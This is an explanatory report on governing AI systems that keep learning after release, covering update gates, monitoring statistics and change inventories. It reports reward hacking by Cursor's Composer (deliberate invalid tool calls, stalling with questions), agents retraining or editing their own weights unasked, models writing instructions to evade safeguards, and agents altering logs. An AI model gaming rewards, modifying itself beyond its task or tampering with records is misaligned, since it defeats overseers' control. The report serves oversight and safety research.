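Feedback loops make long-range forecasting harder. A forecast for June has to account for the emails customers will write in reply to what the assistant sends in May.

The sandbox is most useful for estimating how often ordinary drift under normal use leads to bad outcomes. Developers benefit most from forecasting when defending against attacks, because they need to know whether the messages a particular instance is receiving are making it dangerous.

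The paper proposes this approach but contains no experiments. The closest example of forecasting it cites is a 2025 study by Bigelow and co-authors, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation. That is the mildest form of learning, and success in predicting it is little evidence that six months of changes to a model's weights can be predicted.

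### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works if similar instances develop in similar ways. Weather forecasters know the physics well, yet they cannot predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months away, because tiny unmeasured differences in today's air grow until they dominate the result. Mathematicians call systems that behave this way chaotic.

Learning systems may behave in the same way. Suppose two offices have nearly identical assistants and receive the same email, except that one copy includes the word "always". When the assistants condense their notes, one turns the email into a general rule and the other drops it. From then on, they handle orders differently, get different replies and learn different things.

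If a difference of 0.1% doubles every week, it exceeds 50% after nine weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only a little over three weeks. The doubling time is invented, but with any steady exponential growth, much better measurement extends the forecast only slightly. Randomness in the system's answers doesn't remove the problem, since random systems can amplify small differences too.

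Chaos affects the sandbox's estimates of averages less than its predictions about individual instances. Climate scientists can say how much rain falls in a typical April without forecasting any single day, and a developer might similarly learn that about 3% of instances go wrong without knowing which ones. Even that average is not guaranteed to hold over the few months that matter to a customer.

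### Stable patterns that no test entered

The other obstacle affects the sandbox directly. Rain that falls on one side of a mountain ridge runs into one lake, and rain on the other side runs into another. Someone who follows a thousand raindrops from the western slope will find one lake and have no reason to suspect a second. The lakes are like what mathematicians call attractors, conditions that a system settles into and tends to stay in.

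An assistant with a memory store could develop several self-reinforcing patterns. For example, if it notes that a customer is dishonest, it will look up that note whenever the customer writes, read the new message with suspicion and perhaps add a second note. After ten such notes, a friendly email will hardly change its assessment of the customer. Users can strengthen the pattern by rewarding it, although a weak pattern can sometimes end by chance. The sandbox test would miss the problem if none of the 500 simulated offices included the email that starts it.

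A system can have either problem, both or neither. An attacker makes both worse, because they can search for messages that no normal customer would send, and the bad behaviour may continue long after the messages stop.

Both obstacles are much easier to find than to rule out. Two nearly identical instances that drift far apart show that small differences can grow, and one simulated office that settles into bad behaviour shows that such a pattern exists. To show that neither can happen, testers would need to know about every state the system could reach. If 1% of instances are bad, testers who pick at random will find one after about 100 attempts on average. If they find none in 300, thousands of bad instances may still remain. This sampling also assumes access to the instances people really use, which is impossible before release.

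### Objections to the proposal

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer several objections. The most practical is that existing safeguards, such as filters on a system's output, are enough. They agree that filters will still catch plainly harmful text, but expect filters to miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late. The wholesaler's price list supports their reply. The email containing it was polite and accurate, so a filter would have needed information about who was entitled to receive the list in order to block it.

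Others might say that testing agents fully was already impossible, because users can combine a model with tools and programs that its developer never saw. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept much of this. They answer that agents already adapt, at least within a session, so testing them properly includes studying how they develop. This is a good reason to test more, but it also means the proposal can't offer complete coverage.

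Evaluators already retrain and attack models before release to see what they might become. The forecasts have a similar aim, but they are based on what a particular instance has experienced since release, which those methods do not use. Older research on learning machines tested systems after every step, but those systems learned a known series of narrow tasks. A general assistant that learns separately for each user has far too many tasks and copies to test after every step.

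The hardest objection to answer is that every useful general-purpose system may be chaotic or have hidden patterns of behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede this is possible and say only experiments can settle it. They want evaluators to start with the memory-based assistants already in use, and developers to favour learning rules that keep a system predictable. Both steps would be voluntary, and a developer whose less predictable system sells better has a reason to skip the second.

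## Controlling which changes reach users

Testing before release cannot cover every path a learning system might take, so developers and deployers also have to control which changes reach users. They usually do this with an update gate, which checks changes before they are released. But a gate can only block changes that go through it, and an agent that can edit its own instruction file can bypass it. Developers and deployers therefore first need to find out which parts of the system can change, and who or what can change them.

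### An inventory of what can change

A basic inventory has one row for each part of the system's state. Here is one for a hypothetical software firm whose 60 programmers use a coding assistant from an outside developer:

| Part | Who or what can write to it | How often it changes | Who shares it | Can someone restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer's training program, using feedback from all customers | Up to several times a day | Every customer | Only the developer, from a saved checkpoint |
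| Memory store | The assistant, any programmer on the project and, indirectly, any page or file the assistant reads | Many times a day | The six people on a project | Yes, from last night's backup |
| Tools | The IT department, and the assistant when it installs a software package | About weekly | All 60 programmers | Yes, if someone recorded the old version |
| Instructions | The developer, the project leader and the assistant | The developer's part at any time, the firm's part about monthly | The developer's part: every customer. The firm's part: one project | The firm's part only |

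The second column needs the most care, because write access is often indirect. The assistant can edit any file in the project folder, including the one that contains the project's instructions, but the IT department would probably say that only project leaders write those instructions. To complete the first row, the firm has to ask the developer how often the weights change and whose feedback goes into them.

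A version number does not reliably identify a system that keeps changing. In *Governable Individuals*, a paper about robots that keep learning, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out that a version tag or a weight hash (a short fingerprint computed from the weights) identifies a fixed object. The hash is out of date after the first update in the field, and a provider can replace a model without changing its name.

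Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, proposes a rough score for how hard each part is to govern:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can see one, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, the score is 0.02 for a file in which an agent describes itself, 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weights. The file scores lowest although it changes most often, because anyone can read it and restore the old text. The inputs are guesses, so the scores are useful only for deciding which row to worry about first.

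The items in the table also affect one another. Tallam gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini a new description of itself as decisive and brief, let it collect memories from users who liked that style, and then restored the original, cautious description. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 once the old description was back, so (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 68% of the shift remained. Five tasks and one AI judge provide limited evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A firm that controls changes to an agent's instructions but not to its memory may have less control over the agent's behavior than it expects.

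### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, the company whose Tab feature learns from the suggestions programmers accept, now trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Composer edits files and runs commands, so it can do considerably more harm than Tab. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle ("RL" is reinforcement learning):

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of interaction.
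2. It turns those responses into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the weights and makes the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through suites of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, which look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and its users produce the data for the next round.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the model being trained, and older data makes it more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

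Cursor still prepares and tests each version before release, but it does so several times a day. A five-hour cycle leaves people little time to examine a checkpoint, and Cursor does not say whether anyone has to approve one. It describes the tests as a check that the new version is not worse than the previous one, so small losses can add up. With four releases a day, an overlooked drop of 0.1 percentage points in the refusal rate each time would reach ten points in 25 days. A developer can avoid this by also comparing every checkpoint with one fixed, thoroughly tested version.

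Cursor reports an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old, for Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor is describing its own product, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The reported gains are all in usefulness and speed, and they don't show whether the code is secure, since programmers may keep and be happy with code that has a security hole.

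### Two ways Composer gained rewards without doing the work

Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files or run commands, and some calls are invalid. Cursor originally threw away training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it would then never receive a negative reward.

A calculation with invented rewards shows why training favoured broken calls. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. A broken call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below half. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, which makes them worth −1 in this calculation. Cursor doesn't explain how it discovered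 the habit.

In the other, less obvious episode, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants some of these questions, since many requests are ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised.

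Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed with real users than in a simulation, because people who want their code fixed will complain. They treat each instance of reward hacking as a bug report on the training system. Complaints can reveal failures that annoy users, but they don't help with behaviour that users like and that harms somebody else, such as the unrequested refunds that a simulated customer service agent learned to give.

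Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions had probably passed the release tests at least once, because its training data come from checkpoints already in use. A test suite that checks whether the code works would not necessarily detect that the agent was writing less of it.

### Agents that retrain or rewrite themselves

At Cursor, people built the training program and decided to run it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), by the AI security company Irregular, describes a case in which the agent itself started the training.

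The researchers used one model with freely available weights to power both an application that translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language they had invented, and a coding agent that maintained the application. The application initially scored 0% on test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, but did not mention training. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, trained it on kelp and installed the result, which replaced the model behind both the application and future copies of the agent.

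Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's own code. Capable models suggested retraining even when nothing in the task or the files hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement.

The training had effects nobody had asked for. In one experiment, it removed a refusal the model had learned. In another, the new model memorized sensitive information and could repeat it without access to the source. If an agent trains on a firm's error logs and one contains a customer's password, deleting that log afterwards will not remove the password from the model. Both kinds of change reached every service that used the shared weights.

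The set-up made retraining attractive, because no model could already know kelp and the agent had every tool and permission it needed. The experiment therefore shows what such an agent can do, but it is little evidence of how often one would do it in an ordinary company. Still, retraining was a reasonable engineering answer to the request, so a vague instruction to fix the system is a poor form of authorisation. Irregular concludes that training a model and installing it may each be legitimate, but together they can produce a lasting change that nobody separately approved.

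Taking away the training tools may not be enough to stop a model from changing its own weights, as Fan, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They blocked the standard training methods but let Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, run ordinary Python code that could read and replace its weights. They also gave it its own graded answers to mathematics problems. The model could compare its edited and unedited versions on practice problems, and in the main experiment the software then tested each edit once on problems that the model could not see. The model then decided whether to submit the edit.

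In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It changed one setting uniformly across many layers, and fewer answers ran out of space as a result. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The edit may have helped more by reducing this kind of repetition than by improving the model's mathematics.

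Smaller models in the same family did badly. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 4 billion withdrew its edits after they ruined its performance in tests. The one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that control a body. Only the 27-billion-weight model kept an edit, and it rejected its other proposals.

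*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) showed that models could already take part in their own training, using a system that writes its own training examples and update instructions. Such results are easy to overstate. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes, but that no study has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

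Irregular's agent could both train a model and put it into service, and a deployer should give those permissions to different people or programs. Fan and colleagues' model needed no training software, so the deployer should instead restrict write access to the weights that users' copies load. An agent can experiment on a private copy without affecting anyone, provided that it can't install the result or take the copy elsewhere. The agent also shouldn't decide whether its edit is released, because the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that had destroyed its abilities. The hidden test for the 27-billion-parameter model covered only mathematics, so it would have missed the model no longer refusing harmful requests.

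### Keeping the gate separate

Several recent systems use this separation. *ETA* (2026) covers agents that do physical tasks such as picking up objects. The model may propose an update but cannot rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules. The surrounding software runs the old and new versions on the same task with the same budget, and rejects any update that makes safety worse.

*HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses two checks for changes to the instructions and software around a model, and the agent that proposes a change has no part in judging it. Another agent first looks for shortcuts, such as test answers copied into the instructions, and sends a faulty update back with an explanation. The system abandons the update after a fixed number of failed revisions. Only updates that pass the first check go on to a performance test.

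*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the simpler rule that agents in production should not change their weights at all. It would let agents write new skills (saved procedures) if each skill passes tests in an isolated environment and a person approves it before it joins the permanent library. This is sensible engineering advice, not an experimental result.

Qin and colleagues propose letting a robot learn freely while restricting what it is authorized to do. The robot could get better at gripping glasses without approval, but to enter a new room or use a new kind of tool, it would need a change signed with its operator's key. Software outside the model would check what each proposed action does and block anything beyond the signed limits. They disclose that they built the system they use as an example. They also admit that the guarantee depends on software that can correctly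 judge an action's effects, which remains an open problem for agents with a wide choice of actions. A program can easily enforce an office assistant's spending limit, but it is much harder to write one that can tell whether a polite email gives away a trade secret.

### How good the gates are

A gate uses a few tests to predict whether an update will do harm in situations the tests don't cover. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* measured how well this works for agents that save lessons from experience. Safeguards halved the rate at which harmful updates got through, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The gate's decision matched the result on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, which would be little better than a coin toss for a yes-or-no question.

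The choice of test strongly affects how many harmful updates get through. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared several gates for memory updates. Two of them, trying the update only on the task that prompted it and asking a language model for its opinion, let through much larger shares of harmful updates for about the same improvement. The paper's own method, which looks for evidence against an update, did best, but the comparison needs independent replication.

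The wholesaler's price list shows the problem with the narrower test. The rule that existing customers may have the list came from notes about three real customers. It passes if the gate checks only whether those three now get a quick answer, but fails when it is tested on someone who once bought a single tap. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety.

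If a system proposes enough updates, some bad ones will also pass by chance. If a gate has a 5% chance of passing a useless update, about five out of 100 useless updates will pass. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) deals with this by setting one error budget for all updates, however many there are, and giving each a smaller share than the last. With a total of 5%, the first update might get 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the tenth about 0.005%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, but later updates need much stronger evidence to pass. The method can therefore reject every update indefinitely, as the paper acknowledges. It also limits only the errors that its test can measure, so a test of usefulness does not guarantee safety.

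### Limiting what the weights can learn

Developers use gates to judge an update after the system has learned something. They can also restrict the learning itself, and the method with the best evidence is choosing the training examples carefully.

Bach and colleagues had found that the examples that pull hardest on a model's weights do the most damage to refusals. To measure this, they took 15,000 harmless examples and trained two models on different selections of 3,000. The attack success rates afterwards were:

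| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Strongest pull on the weights | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Medium pull | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Examples with the weakest pull did even less harm, but the models then learned slightly less about the task. Many of the damaging examples were questions with very short answers, which conflicted with the models' tendency to answer at length. A company that collects feedback in large batches, as Cursor does, could in principle rank its examples this way before each update, but nobody appears to have tried it on rewards from live users.

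A developer can also cap how far the weights may move from a tested checkpoint. If θ₀ is the tested set of weights and θ the current set, learning stops when the distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ reaches a limit R. Earlier research that Bach and colleagues build on gives some reason to think this could work. It describes a "safety basin", a region around a well-behaved model's weights within which the model stays safe. The basin has sharp edges, so a model can move some way with little effect and then suddenly lose its safeguards.

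R is hard to choose because the edge may be close in one direction and distant in another, and a limit strict enough for the worst direction could prevent most useful learning. The basin can also change during training. A score for its size fell from 78.5 to 57.0 when Bach and colleagues trained the Qwen model on randomly selected harmless examples. Even a short distance can change behaviour. In an earlier session, Fan and colleagues' model altered two of its matrices (tables of weights) by 0.6% and 0.1% of their size, and its accuracy rose by a small but statistically significant 1.1 points. A limit on changes in measured behaviour is easier to justify. The developer could pause learning whenever the refusal rate fell more than two points below the tested checkpoint's, though this depends entirely on how good the test is.

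Repeating safety training with each update is the other main option. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) protected refusals using methods that researchers had designed to stop models forgetting old skills. Some of these methods penalise changes from the earlier model, which is a softer kind of cap. Others store old examples and mix them into the new training data. Both kinds preserved safety on three models and three tasks, even when the new data included harmful examples. DER, which replays stored examples, worked best and still preserved safety when a large share of the data was harmful.

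That compares well with the brief safety training that Shao and colleagues added at the end of self-training, which recovered only about three points. The timing may explain part of the difference, but the two studies used different models and tests. The models in *Unforgotten Safety* were small, with 2 to 7 billion weights, and are now old, and each learned from a prepared dataset. The study gives good reason to include safety examples in every update, but it doesn't prove that they will be enough after thousands of updates.

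### Readable memory and predictable rules

A system can learn a good deal without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with frozen weights could learn from feedback in ordinary work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that memory can do much of what people expect from weight updates. It also warns that a growing memory needs management, because the system may retrieve irrelevant or false entries, or apply old lessons to work that has changed.

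Keeping the memory as text lets people and programs inspect it, which proved useful in a case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), models in training summarised long tasks so that they could continue after their working space filled up. In one training run for an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries containing unauthorised instructions that resembled attempts to get round safeguards. At least one of them changed the model's later behaviour.

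Still, someone can read what a system has stored without knowing how much it will matter. The wholesaler's manager might read "confirm orders without delay" and think it excellent advice. Tallam therefore rates memory as only moderately observable, even when all of it is legible.

A developer can make the effect of a note easier to predict by limiting where it applies. In a strict version of this, *ETA* saves the steps of a successful task and loads them only when the environment, the task number and the wording of the task all match. *ETA* also forbids agents to reuse old coordinates, since an object may have moved. In the office, a rule of this type would apply the one-hour deadline only to the supplier that set it, not to the £2,300 order from another firm. However, the assistant would learn nothing general, so if a second supplier introduced the same deadline, the assistant would have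 to learn it again.

This makes single lessons more predictable, but thousands of them together may still produce an unpredictable system, and there is very little experimental evidence on that. A predetermined change control plan, like those medical device makers use, also depends on each change being narrow.

### Whether a fixed system is safer

All these limits have drawbacks, and some researchers think the caution behind them is mistaken. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that a fixed system is not a safe alternative, because the world changes around it. Customers' habits shift, machines wear out and laws change. The system's own actions also change its surroundings. For example, when a ride-hailing service sends a driver across town, it has one fewer car in the area the driver left. A system that was safe at release may therefore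 become unsafe if it doesn't adapt to these changes.

They limit the claim to systems that get a trustworthy signal of their performance and whose surroundings are too complex to master in advance. A program that plays draughts perfectly, for example, does not need to keep learning. Where both conditions hold, they think ignoring the signal is wasteful and sometimes dangerous. In a simulation, a controller trained to balance a pendulum failed as the joint gradually rusted, but one that kept learning did not.

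Their commercial examples are Cursor Tab and Lyft, the ride-hailing company. Tab updates every one and a half to two hours, and its learning led it to show 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021 Lyft introduced a system that learned continuously how to match drivers with passengers. Lyft credits it with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. These figures come from the companies themselves and show that continual learning can be commercially valuable. They are weak evidence on safety, since both systems do one narrow job with results that are easy to count. Even so, Lyft took the precaution of alternating between the old and new systems in live use before introducing the new one everywhere.

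Developers can instead retrain a fixed system on a schedule and test it each time. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of learning, but object that people then decide when and how the system changes, which limits it to what people know, and that performance falls between updates. If a system loses d points of performance a day and the developer updates it every T days, the average loss is about d × T / 2. At 0.1 points a day, the average loss would be 1.5 points with monthly updates and 0.35 with weekly updates.

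For most office work, an average loss of 1.5 points seems acceptable in exchange for a proper test. Cursor's cycle suggests that the delay can be far shorter than a month if the tests are automatic, although a shorter delay means less scrutiny. Some uses need faster adaptation. A robot on another planet can't wait for its engineers to notice that a joint is stiff, and a fraud detector may face new tricks every day. Even then, the robot's engineers could let it adjust its grip within set limits and keep the rest of its behaviour fixed.

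A system can look up much of what changes in the world. The wholesaler's assistant doesn't need to learn this week's price of a tap if it can read the supplier's list. Its behavior needs to change far less often, and the office manager could review those changes once a month.

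## Monitoring the system in use

Some harmful changes will get through any update gate, and others, such as notes an assistant writes during the day, may never go through one. The system therefore needs a monitor after release, which is a person, program or model that watches it and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. The detection delay is the time from the start of harmful behaviour to the alarm. A more sensitive monitor usually shortens this delay but raises more false alarms.

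Suppose an electricity company has an assistant that answers 100,000 customer enquiries a day and keeps one memory store for all of them. The company counts an answer as a violation if it reveals another customer's details or promises money that nobody has approved.

### Setting up the monitoring

The company first records a baseline of how the system behaved when people last judged it acceptable. It saves the system's whole state, which consists of the model version, the memory store, the tools and the instructions. It also measures the violation rate in real use, which takes longer than a day. If reviewers read 1,000 answers a day for two weeks and find 70 violations, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 0.6%.

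Next, the company sets up a log of the assistant's answers and the changes to its state. The log should show which notes, model and tools the assistant used for each answer, and the time and cause of each change. Without this, the company might discover in June that the assistant has been promising refunds and be unable to find the note that caused this. Al-Tawaha and colleagues point out that an agent can leave a password out of its reply and still write it to a file, so the log should also cover files and tool calls. The assistant must not be able to edit the log, since agents in the Hugging Face break-in altered some records of their own actions.

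Once a week, the company gives the same test questions to a copy of the assistant with learning switched off. A fixed test covers only what somebody thought to ask, so reviewers also read a random sample of real answers. They can read a separate batch where the stakes are high, such as every refund above £200, but should leave it out of the violation rate. The reviewers need checking too, because if they start wrongly marking one safe answer in 200 as a violation, the measured rate doubles from 0.5% to 1% even though the assistant has not changed. The company can catch this by mixing answers that senior staff have already judged into the sample.

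The last step is to set alarm thresholds and a response deadline, and to name who receives the alarms, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Each alarm should include the relevant log entries. The staff who dealt with the July outage before the Hugging Face break-in lacked that kind of context.

Each signal has its own blind spots:

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Log of state changes | New notes, tools and permissions, including ones nobody approved | What an update to the weights taught the system, and harmless-looking notes that cause harm later |
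| Fixed test questions | Worse behaviour on the subjects they cover | Anything nobody thought to ask, and changes in a system that recognises the test |
| Random sample of real answers | Common violations, including unexpected kinds | Rare violations, and harm that only a series of answers reveals |
| Mix of actions | A jump in refunds, emails or other actions | Harmful content when the mix looks normal |
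| Complaints | Failures that annoy customers | Failures that customers like or never notice |

The mix of actions is cheap to watch because nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose comparing an agent's recent actions with a reference period by means of a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

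Here pᵢ is the recent share of action i and qᵢ is its share in the reference period. Suppose 70% of the assistant's actions used to be account look-ups, 25% were replies and 5% were refunds, and the shares are now 50%, 25% and 25%. Then D = 0.23, compared with zero for two identical mixes. If D never exceeds 0.02 in ordinary weeks, somebody should find out why the share of refunds has increased fivefold. Marín and Chaudhary have built the software but have not yet published a quantitative test of it. They also describe a kind of harm that a reviewer would miss by reading actions one at a time. One transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit.

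Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the handling of complaints borrow from drug safety, which relies partly on reports of suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale. The electricity company could put a "report this answer" button next to every reply.

### Change in the system or in its users

Suppose the violation rate rises from 0.5% in March to 1% in June. The assistant may have changed, but customers may also be making different requests. After a price rise, for example, more of them will ask for refunds, and those requests are harder to handle safely. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other possible sources of drift, including the documents a system searches, its tools, its users' feedback and its rules for refusing requests.

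To separate these causes, the company can run the same requests through a frozen copy of the March system. The memoryless twin did a similar job in the Enron experiment. The company replays 10,000 requests from June:

- The current assistant commits 100 violations, or 1%.
- The frozen copy commits 80, or 0.8%.

The frozen copy has not changed since March, so the rise from 0.5% to 0.8% comes from changes in the requests. The remaining 0.2 points come from changes in the assistant. The company should also test the current assistant on the March requests, because the assistant may have become worse only at the kind of request that is now common.

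A difference of 20 violations could easily be due to chance if the two systems had answered separate batches of requests. Since they answered the same ones, the company can focus on the requests where only one system failed. Suppose both systems fail on 70 requests, the current assistant alone fails on 30, and the frozen copy alone fails on 10. If the assistant's changes had no effect, each of those 40 one-sided failures would be equally likely to come from either system, and a split this uneven would happen only about once in 450 comparisons.

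Replaying conversations through the frozen March copy has some practical limits. A customer who got a different first answer would have written a different second message, so the replay is reliable only until the two conversations diverge. The frozen copy also lacks everything the assistant has learned since March. It cannot leak the details of a customer who joined in May, so it looks safer than it would be with up-to-date records. The replay must use recorded or simulated tools so that it doesn't issue real refunds a second time. If the company rents the model from a developer, the developer has to keep the March version available.

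### How quickly a daily count catches a change

Reviewers read 1,000 answers a day and, at the usual violation rate of 0.5%, find an average of five violations. The company sets an alarm to go off when they find 12 or more in a day. At the usual rate, this happens by chance about once every 183 days, causing a false alarm.

If the violation rate doubles to 1%, the average daily count rises to ten, and the count has a 30% chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 12 on any given day. The alarm therefore takes an average of 1 / 0.30 = 3.3 days to sound. In that time the assistant gives about 330,000 answers, including roughly 1,650 more violations than usual. Lowering the threshold to ten would cut the delay to 1.8 days, but it would cause a false alarm about once a month, and people soon stop taking such an alarm seriously.

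Reading ten times as many answers helps a great deal:

| | 1,000 answers a day, alarm at 12 | 10,000 answers a day, alarm at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number of violations found | 5 | 50 |
| Time between false alarms | 183 days | 230 days |
| Average delay if the rate rises to 1% | 3.3 days | 1 day |
| Average delay if the rate rises to 0.6% | 50 days | 9 days |

If each answer takes a minute to read, the larger sample needs about 20 full-time reviewers instead of two. An AI model could do most of the reading, but its mistakes would also need monitoring.

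Slow drift is a problem even with a good threshold. If the violation rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a week, it takes 50 weeks to double. With the smaller sample, the first alarm will probably come within three months, when a typical day still has only about six violations. The next day's count will probably look normal, and the reviewers may well decide that the alarm was false. If the company also resets its baseline every month, the threshold will rise with the violation rate.

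Reviewing a sample of answers does not work for harm that is rare but severe. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, and one of them tells a customer that it is safe to open a live fuse box. Reviewers who read 1% of the answers will see one like it about every 100 days. If the rate of such answers doubles, they will see one about every 50 days, and it will take them years to be sure that anything has changed.

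### Alarms that allow constant checking

An alarm that judges each day separately throws away the evidence from the days before. A cumulative sum, a method from the 1950s, keeps it:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + x(t) − 7)

Here x(t) is the number of violations on day t, and 7 is between the usual count of 5 and the count of 10 the company wants to detect. On an ordinary day the sum usually falls back towards zero. If the counts are 9, 10, 8 and 11, it climbs to 2, 5, 6 and 10. An alarm set at 10 would sound on the fourth day, although no single day reached 12. The method also helps detect slow drift, because the sum keeps climbing once the average count passes 7. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* treats monitoring language models in general as a problem of this type, where a higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

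Ordinary statistical tests assume a single look at the data, so daily checking makes them unreliable. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated on fresh data every day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends methods that stay valid whenever someone checks or stops. It also says that a harmless shift should not set off a costly response. If more customers start writing in Polish, the mix of requests has changed, but the company needs an alarm only if the answers get worse.

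*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) bases such an alarm on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets every day that the violation rate is above the permitted limit, at odds that give no advantage while the rate is within it. If the rate stays within the limit, the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. The company can therefore check as often as it likes and sound the alarm at £20. This limits false alarms but does not by itself ensure quick detection, and the paper bounds the delay only under certain conditions.

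For a model that keeps changing its own weights, the most relevant work is by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. Their alarm compares the average error since release, measured on whichever version was running at the time, with the error of the original model. It sounds when

L(t) > U + ε

L(t) is a cautious lower estimate of the average error since release, U is a cautious upper estimate of the original error, and ε is the deterioration the operator will tolerate. If U is 6% and ε is 2 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the operator can be confident that the average has passed 8%.

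However, long averages react slowly. If the true error rate is 5% for 300 days and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 129 days to pass 8%. An operator could start a new average every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Most answers a system gives in real use are also never labelled right or wrong. Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty instead, and adjust the alarm's cut-off for every updated version using a fixed set of examples with known answers. In their experiments, the alarm reliably detected deterioration and did not go off falsely. But they tested classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories, and the alarm may not go off if a model becomes confidently wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones and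 still limits false alarms. The electricity company could have an AI model label all 100,000 answers and use the reviewers' 1,000 labels to correct for its mistakes.

### Checking memory before an answer is written

An alarm based on averages can't stop harm that is serious the first time it happens. To prevent that harm, the company has to check each answer before the customer sees it. If the danger comes from the assistant's memory, a program can check the memory even before the assistant writes anything.

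Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of a medical practice whose assistant has stored notes about one patient's diabetes and her family's heart disease. Another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes because they concern the same illness. A monitor can detect the danger at this point, before the assistant answers. It lists the people and details in the request and in each retrieved note, and compares them. It also checks how old the notes are and how closely they resemble the request. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspicious notes, answer without memory or pass the request to a person.

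The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the simulated medical practice and 98.4% in the simulated university registrar's office. It did better overall than monitors built on American privacy rules for medical and student records.

The false alarms are less impressive. The paper gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of alarms that were correct. Precision follows from the other two figures:

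precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

In the medical practice, the F1 score of 0.692 corresponds to a precision of about 0.54, so roughly 46% of the alarms were false. In the registrar's office, the F1 score of 0.573 corresponds to a precision of about 0.40, so roughly 60% were false. These figures are approximate because the F1 scores are averages over eight memory designs.

In ordinary use, a larger share of the monitor's alarms would probably be false. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test requests lead to a violation. With the medical figures, the monitor catches 194 of them and wrongly flags about 167 of the 800 safe requests, or 21%. If only ten requests in 1,000 lead to a violation, it still catches nearly all ten but also flags more than 200 safe ones, so about 95% of its alarms are false. The labels also came from the study's error-prone AI judge.

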